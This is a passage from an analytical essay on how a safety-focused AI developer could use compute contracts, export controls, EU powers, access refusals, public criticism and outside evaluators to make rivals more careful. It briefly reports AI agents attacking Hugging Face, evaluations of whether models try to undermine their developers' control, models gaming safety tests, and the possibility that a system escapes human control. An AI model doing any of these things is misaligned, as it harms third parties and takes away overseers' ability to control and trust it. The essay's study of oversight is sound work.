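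Musk also wrote, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that SpaceX could take this compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The companies' announcement did not include this condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not tell whether the contract did.

This is the closest thing in the AI industry to the leaders' power in the Jena experiment, because one developer controls something another needs and has publicly made access to it depend on good behaviour. But Musk did not define the behaviour he would punish, and he would be judging a competitor. He called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal and changed his mind after spending time with its senior staff. He could presumably change it again, and once the initial periods end, SpaceX can cancel without proving any harm.

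### What a cut-off would cost

We can roughly estimate what Anthropic would lose from exclusion, to compare with what it would gain from free riding. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If each dollar of compute brings in the same revenue, losing the compute it rents from SpaceX for $3.1 billion a month would reduce its monthly revenue by about $6.4 billion. After saving the rent, Anthropic would be about $3.3 billion a month worse off.

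This probably overstates the immediate loss, because Anthropic uses some of its compute for research and would give up its least valuable work first. Still, even if a six-week delay in training cost Anthropic several billion dollars, a few months without this compute could easily cost more. Losing access to shared threat information would almost certainly cost less than the delay.

The notice period weakens the threat in short disputes. A developer that refused a six-week delay would finish those six weeks of training before losing any compute, and would have three months to look for a replacement. Anthropic has made switching easier by building software that moves work between different companies' chips. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic's wide range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller developer would have. But SpaceX's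 share of Anthropic's compute would be very hard to replace quickly. At $3.1 billion a month, it will cost more per quarter than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026.

Cancelling could also be expensive for SpaceX. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. But in June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity because compute was so scarce. During a shortage, excluding a customer costs the supplier little and does the customer great harm. If compute became plentiful, exclusion would cost the supplier more, and the customer could easily find another supplier.

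A supplier may prefer to use this power to get more money. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that SpaceX could cancel its contract with Anthropic in a shortage and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the arrangement works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), which reports the exchange, adds that SpaceX has similar exit clauses with Google and the developer Reflection AI.

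Anthropic could try using its own right to cancel, for instance by threatening to leave unless SpaceX tested its models more carefully. The threat would be weak while other customers were waiting for the capacity, because SpaceX would soon find a new tenant and Anthropic would be short of compute again.

A safety leader that owned compute would be in a much better position. Google, for example, could require outside testing before release as a condition of its next contract with Anthropic. A condition both companies had agreed to in advance would be clearer than Musk's, and Anthropic would know how to comply. But Google would be using its control of a scarce input to restrict a competitor, which again raises the antitrust risk. It would also have to accept the same testing itself for anyone to believe that safety was its reason.

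### Export controls

Governments can exclude a developer without giving up sales of their own. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export many advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The Dutch government has also kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines there.

Export controls on advanced chips have made compute harder for Chinese developers to get. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. But Chinese companies have found partial substitutes, including domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are only months behind the best models overall.

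The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they give those developers little reason to be more careful. The United States imposed the controls for national security reasons, and a Chinese developer cannot regain access by testing its models better. Followers in Jena, by contrast, could avoid exclusion by contributing.

The United States could make the controls more like this by offering chips in return for safety measures it could verify. It has been willing to trade access for revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. A safety leader can argue for requiring safety measures instead, but only the government can offer that deal.

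### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has also used export restrictions against Anthropic's models. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the cybersecurity-focused Mythos 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, the order forced Anthropic to shut the models down, and officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards.

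The exclusion was short. On 26 June the government let some US companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the restrictions four days later, after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic, joined by companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed an industry-wide scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

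This could be an example of a brief exclusion leading to better safety practices, but the reason for the order is disputed. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never told Anthropic why it had imposed the restrictions. If so, other developers could hardly have known how to avoid the same treatment.

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove guardrails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. If both accounts are right, the same government penalised Anthropic first for keeping restrictions on its models and later for having safeguards that were too weak. The first penalty resembles antisocial punishment, because Anthropic was being more cautious than the government wanted. A safety leader that asks for stronger government powers risks officials using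 them this way.

### Europe's power to restrict a model

The European Commission's power is more clearly about safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

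Losing the EU market could cost a developer much more than the fine. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that earned this much every quarter would have an annual turnover of about $67 billion and face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. If a tenth of its sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $6.7 billion in revenue. The one-tenth is invented, but Europe is a large market that few developers would readily give up.

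The power applies to developers from any country that sell in the EU, including those that ignore Anthropic's example. It is less useful against a developer that takes risks before release, because the Act generally does not cover research on models not yet on the market. A developer could also launch a model elsewhere first and accept losing European sales in order to move quickly.

Anthropic can't decide when the Commission uses this power, but its example could affect what the Commission demands. If one developer shows that a safeguard works and is affordable, its rivals will find it harder to tell a regulator that the safeguard is impractical. This is one way a safety leader can benefit from someone else's power to exclude.

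### Anthropic's refusals of model access

Anthropic can refuse customers more easily than it can put pressure on suppliers, since customers reach its Claude models through systems that it controls or has agreed to. It has done so on several occasions, but the stated reasons did not include a developer's poor safety record:

| Who lost or lacks access | Date | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Breach of terms that ban using Claude to build competing products |
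| Companies under Chinese control | September 2025 | National security and the use of Claude to help develop rival models |
| Users without approval for Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | The risk of misuse in cybersecurity and biology |

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, a programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it was normal to evaluate other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception was sensible because rivals need to study Claude's safeguards to learn from them.

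The refusal had no obvious effect on OpenAI's plans. OpenAI released GPT-5 within days, but the model must have been nearly finished by then, so the release is little evidence of what a long exclusion would do. OpenAI did not retaliate by cutting off Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

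Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a maker of programming software, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought it instead. In both cases Anthropic seems to have been protecting itself from a competitor, which is a common commercial reason for refusing a customer.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended an existing ban to companies more than 50% owned by entities in places such as China, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

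OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all develop their own models, among the companies that the ban could affect. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the absence of OpenAI's products from China had encouraged the growth of Chinese models, and that some people in China used VPNs to hide their location and get around such blocks. The ban may still have slowed Chinese developers down, since it is hard to know how good their models would be if they had always had free access to Claude. But it could not have made them more careful, because they could regain access only by changing their owners.

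Access to Mythos 5.2 comes closer to a safety rule. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Access therefore depends on an applicant's field of work, not on how carefully it develops AI. A rival denied Mythos could still use Fable for most other work.

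### What a rival would lose

Suppose Anthropic did make access depend on safety, and told a rival that it would lose Claude unless it delayed its next training run by six weeks. If refusing saved the rival $1 billion, and using Claude instead of the next best coding model was worth $300 million a year to it, the rival would have to go without Claude for more than three years before its losses matched its savings. These figures are invented, but $300 million a year is a high estimate for a company that can use its own models for the same work.

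A company that loses access to Claude loses only the difference in value between Claude and the best substitute, which is much smaller than Claude's full value. Open-weight models limit this difference. They are some months behind the leading models, but once a company has downloaded one, no developer can take it away. Even if all the leading developers agreed to refuse a company, it would be set back by only those months.

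A company without a strong model of its own, such as a maker of programming tools, could lose most of its business if Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. But such a company is not training the most dangerous models. The developers whose restraint matters most need Claude least, so the threat of losing access would strongly influence mainly companies whose restraint matters less.

Rivals may also think they have far more than $1 billion to gain from moving quickly. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own beyond a few measures. If other developers see the race the same way, they might accept almost any commercial penalty to avoid falling behind.

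### What the leader gives up

A leader that refuses to sell to a company loses the revenue from those sales. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the ban as the first such limit by a US AI company. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That was a substantial amount for Anthropic in 2025, so a developer will sometimes give up significant revenue to exclude others when it thinks the reason is important enough.

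Anthropic may have more freedom than most companies to make this kind of sacrifice. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But this freedom is much less useful against Google, Amazon or Microsoft. If Anthropic refused to let one of them use Claude, it would lose a large customer and anger a company that supplies its compute. It would have to expect retaliation, even if only a worse offer the next time it needed more chips.

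Refusing access could still help a safety leader by protecting its lead. If rivals find it harder to distil Claude, Anthropic can delay a model for longer before they catch up. With a lead of a few months, it could delay a model by six weeks and still be ahead. Unlike the threat of exclusion in the experiments, this benefit doesn't depend on rivals changing their behaviour. It lasts only as long as rivals can't get the same help elsewhere.

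## Public criticism as a sanction

A safety leader that cannot cut off a rival's compute can still criticise that rival in public. This requires no contract, and a company that criticises on its own runs much less antitrust risk than a coalition that expels a member. In laboratory experiments, disapproval can raise contributions even when it doesn't reduce the target's earnings, but fines raise contributions more. AI developers have disclosed more about their safety work after criticism, but it is hard to find a case in which criticism made a developer give up something expensive.

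### Disapproval points and fines

A fine takes money from someone and shows them that others disapprove. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, separated the two effects. Students in Indiana and Lyon played 30 rounds in groups of four, with 20 units per round and α = 0.4. In the middle ten rounds, each member saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten points.

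In 12 groups, each point was a fine of 10% of the target's earnings for that round, and the player who gave it had to pay for it. In 11 other groups, the points only expressed disapproval and had no direct effect on either player's earnings.

Average contributions rose from 6.0 units in the first ten rounds to 11.1 in the middle ten with fines, and from 6.6 to 9.0 with disapproval points. The two kinds of group contributed similar amounts in the first five of the middle rounds, but by the tenth, groups with fines contributed significantly more. When members could no longer give fines or disapproval points, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

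Disapproval therefore added about 12% of the endowment to contributions, roughly half as much as fines did. This estimate is uncertain because no group played all 30 rounds without points. Contributions usually recover after a restart, which would exaggerate the effect, and usually decline over time, which would hide some of it.

Disapproval cost the groups less than fines did. Earnings rose immediately in the groups with disapproval points, while in the groups with fines, the cost of the fines at first outweighed the gain from higher contributions. By the last five of these rounds, the two sets of groups had similar earnings.

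The effect also depended on people staying in the same group. In three other sessions, members could express disapproval but the groups changed every round, and contributions averaged only 5.0 units. AI developers are more like the fixed groups, since the same few companies compete for years.

One critic was not enough to raise contributions, which is a less encouraging result for a safety leader. People who received disapproval points tended to give more in the next round only if they had received more than 15 of the 30 possible points, and a single critic could give at most ten. When points carried fines, people usually gave more after receiving even one. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval only when they see some agreement among their critics, whereas one determined member can keep contributions high with fines. But these groups had no leader, and a respected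 leader's disapproval might count for more than an anonymous member's.

Masclet and colleagues think shame may explain why the points worked. A company can't feel shame, so criticism has little effect on it unless people act on that criticism, such as employees who are embarrassed by their employer or customers who go elsewhere. Amodei describes one way this can happen, in which recruits told other companies why they chose Anthropic.

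### xAI and the missing report on Grok 4

When leading developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card (also called a model card) describing how they tested it and what dangers they found. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without one. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, listed rivals of xAI that do publish system cards, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*).

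xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about five weeks after the criticism. The company has continued to publish cards since then, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November.

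This looks like a success for the critics, especially as xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without such reports, but there are other possible explanations. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks, and it may simply have been late, as Google and OpenAI had been with some of their cards. At the end of July it also said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to write a safety framework and report on their models' risks.

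The law is an even more plausible reason for xAI's later disclosures. In a framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) says it complies with California's new transparency law, which took effect two days later. The critics probably hastened the first model card, but the evidence is mostly the timing. It would help to know when xAI's staff started writing the card.

Criticism may also lead a company to publish a card without making it more careful. xAI released a risk management framework at about the same time as its card, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, which the critique describes as almost irrelevant to catastrophic misalignment.

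The content of the cards has also varied. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the risks of malicious use and loss of control. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI says the primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. A decline in safety reporting once critics move on would resemble the fall in contributions after the disapproval points ended, but one card is not enough to establish such a decline.

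### Criticism of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

The effect of criticism is easier to judge when the critics ask for specific changes. In its summer AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed clauses that severely restricted what people could say about the company.

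AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing policies, then reviewed OpenAI's policy with experts and sent detailed findings to the company's leaders. OpenAI later expanded the policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI has an interest in showing that its work succeeds, but it published its full feedback, so anyone can check which suggestions OpenAI adopted. This is better evidence than the timing of a model card, although AIWI is not a rival developer and first made its criticisms privately.

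### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published several editions of its index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral received failing grades.

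Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies. As evidence that the companies care, he said five of the nine had completed the institute's survey, whereas few had shown interest at first. The three companies that failed were all among the four that did not respond. Not responding may have lowered their grades, since reviewers had less information about them, but it also suggests that the index has the least influence on the companies with the worst records.

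The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. A ranking is particularly bad at preventing this because none of the leading companies loses its place if they all weaken the same commitment. The index may have delayed these changes, but it did not prevent them.

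The index may also matter less in China. The institute acknowledged in 2025 that it grades companies partly on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI.

Researchers could measure the index's influence by comparing the practices it grades with similar practices it doesn't. If companies improved mainly on the graded ones after the first edition, the index probably made a difference.

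### Evaluators inside the companies

Critics can only respond to what they can see, such as the lack of a system card for Grok 4. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer ignored a worrying test result. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) complained that even the best companies lacked independent oversight.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Sam Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise also followed revelations that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's example may therefore have mattered less than public alarm.

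In October Anthropic gave this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

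OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside the models.

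EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz give the main terms for the two most comparable teams:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Unwelcome findings | Anthropic cannot veto them | OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
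| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within set categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence |

Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers judge how much the evaluators were unable to show them.

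Safety researchers quickly criticised OpenAI for offering less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is too early to know whether the criticism will improve the terms, but Altman's promise at least gave critics a clear standard. A leader that persuades rivals to make specific public promises therefore makes it easier to criticise them later.

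Evaluators with good access have already disagreed with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Few outsiders could have made this criticism, since it relied on extensive private data.

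Evaluators may also get a company to correct its own account. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Readers can compare the two reviews, so METR's influence is easier to trace than a social media critic's.

But a developer that lets evaluators in gives its critics more information to use against it. NPR reports that METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. A more secretive rival might be taking the same risks without attracting attention. Voluntary evaluation therefore puts the companies that accept it at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to require it of every leading developer.

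Even full access would not make an AI developer's conduct as visible as a contribution in the laboratory. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Models may also have learned to do well on safety tests without becoming safer. Evaluators can therefore disagree about the same evidence, and a company can dismiss criticism as one opinion among several.

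### Doubts about the critic's motives

A company can also dismiss a rival's criticism as self-interested, much as the Trump administration dismissed the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises developers of open models, and that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral also has a commercial interest, because it sells open models, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

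A critic's motives matter less when anyone can check the criticism. Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could see they were right that Grok 4 had no system card. If Anthropic accused a rival of cutting its safety tests short, outsiders would have to trust Anthropic or wait for an independent evaluator to investigate.

A critic's own record probably matters too. A company would find it awkward to complain about a rival's missing safety report if it had published its own reports late, or to ask others to slow down after weakening its own commitment to pause. The punishers in Hoeft and Mill's study got others to contribute while contributing much less themselves, but they could impose heavy fines. A leader who can only criticise probably depends much more on setting a good example.

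### What critics risk

In Masclet and colleagues' experiment, members saw how many points they had received but not who had given them, so they could not retaliate against a particular critic. A company criticised in public usually knows who its critics are. Retaliation has weakened peer punishment in some experiments but not in others. It may be a greater danger for an AI developer that depends on its rivals.

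When Marks criticised Grok 4 in 2025, Anthropic and xAI were simply competitors. xAI's owner, SpaceX, has since become one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be careful when discussing Grok, even if SpaceX never threatens to withhold that compute.

Employees often know the most about a company's safety practices, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that the three voiced their concerns about the evaluator programme after OpenAI fired them, so those statements can't have been the reason for the firings. The firings could discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

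The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over guardrails, which ended in the "supply chain risk" label, is the clearest example of a developer being punished for a stand on safety. But Anthropic was resisting a powerful customer, not criticising a rival, so the dispute is weak evidence of how rivals respond to criticism. It does show that a safety leader may be punished by someone outside the group it is trying to lead. Other developers also want military work, and they may conclude that following Anthropic's example is too risky.

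Independent evaluators are in a better position to criticise because they don't compete with the companies they assess or rent compute from them, but they still need those companies' permission to enter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that lasts only six weeks, so OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by not inviting Transluce back.
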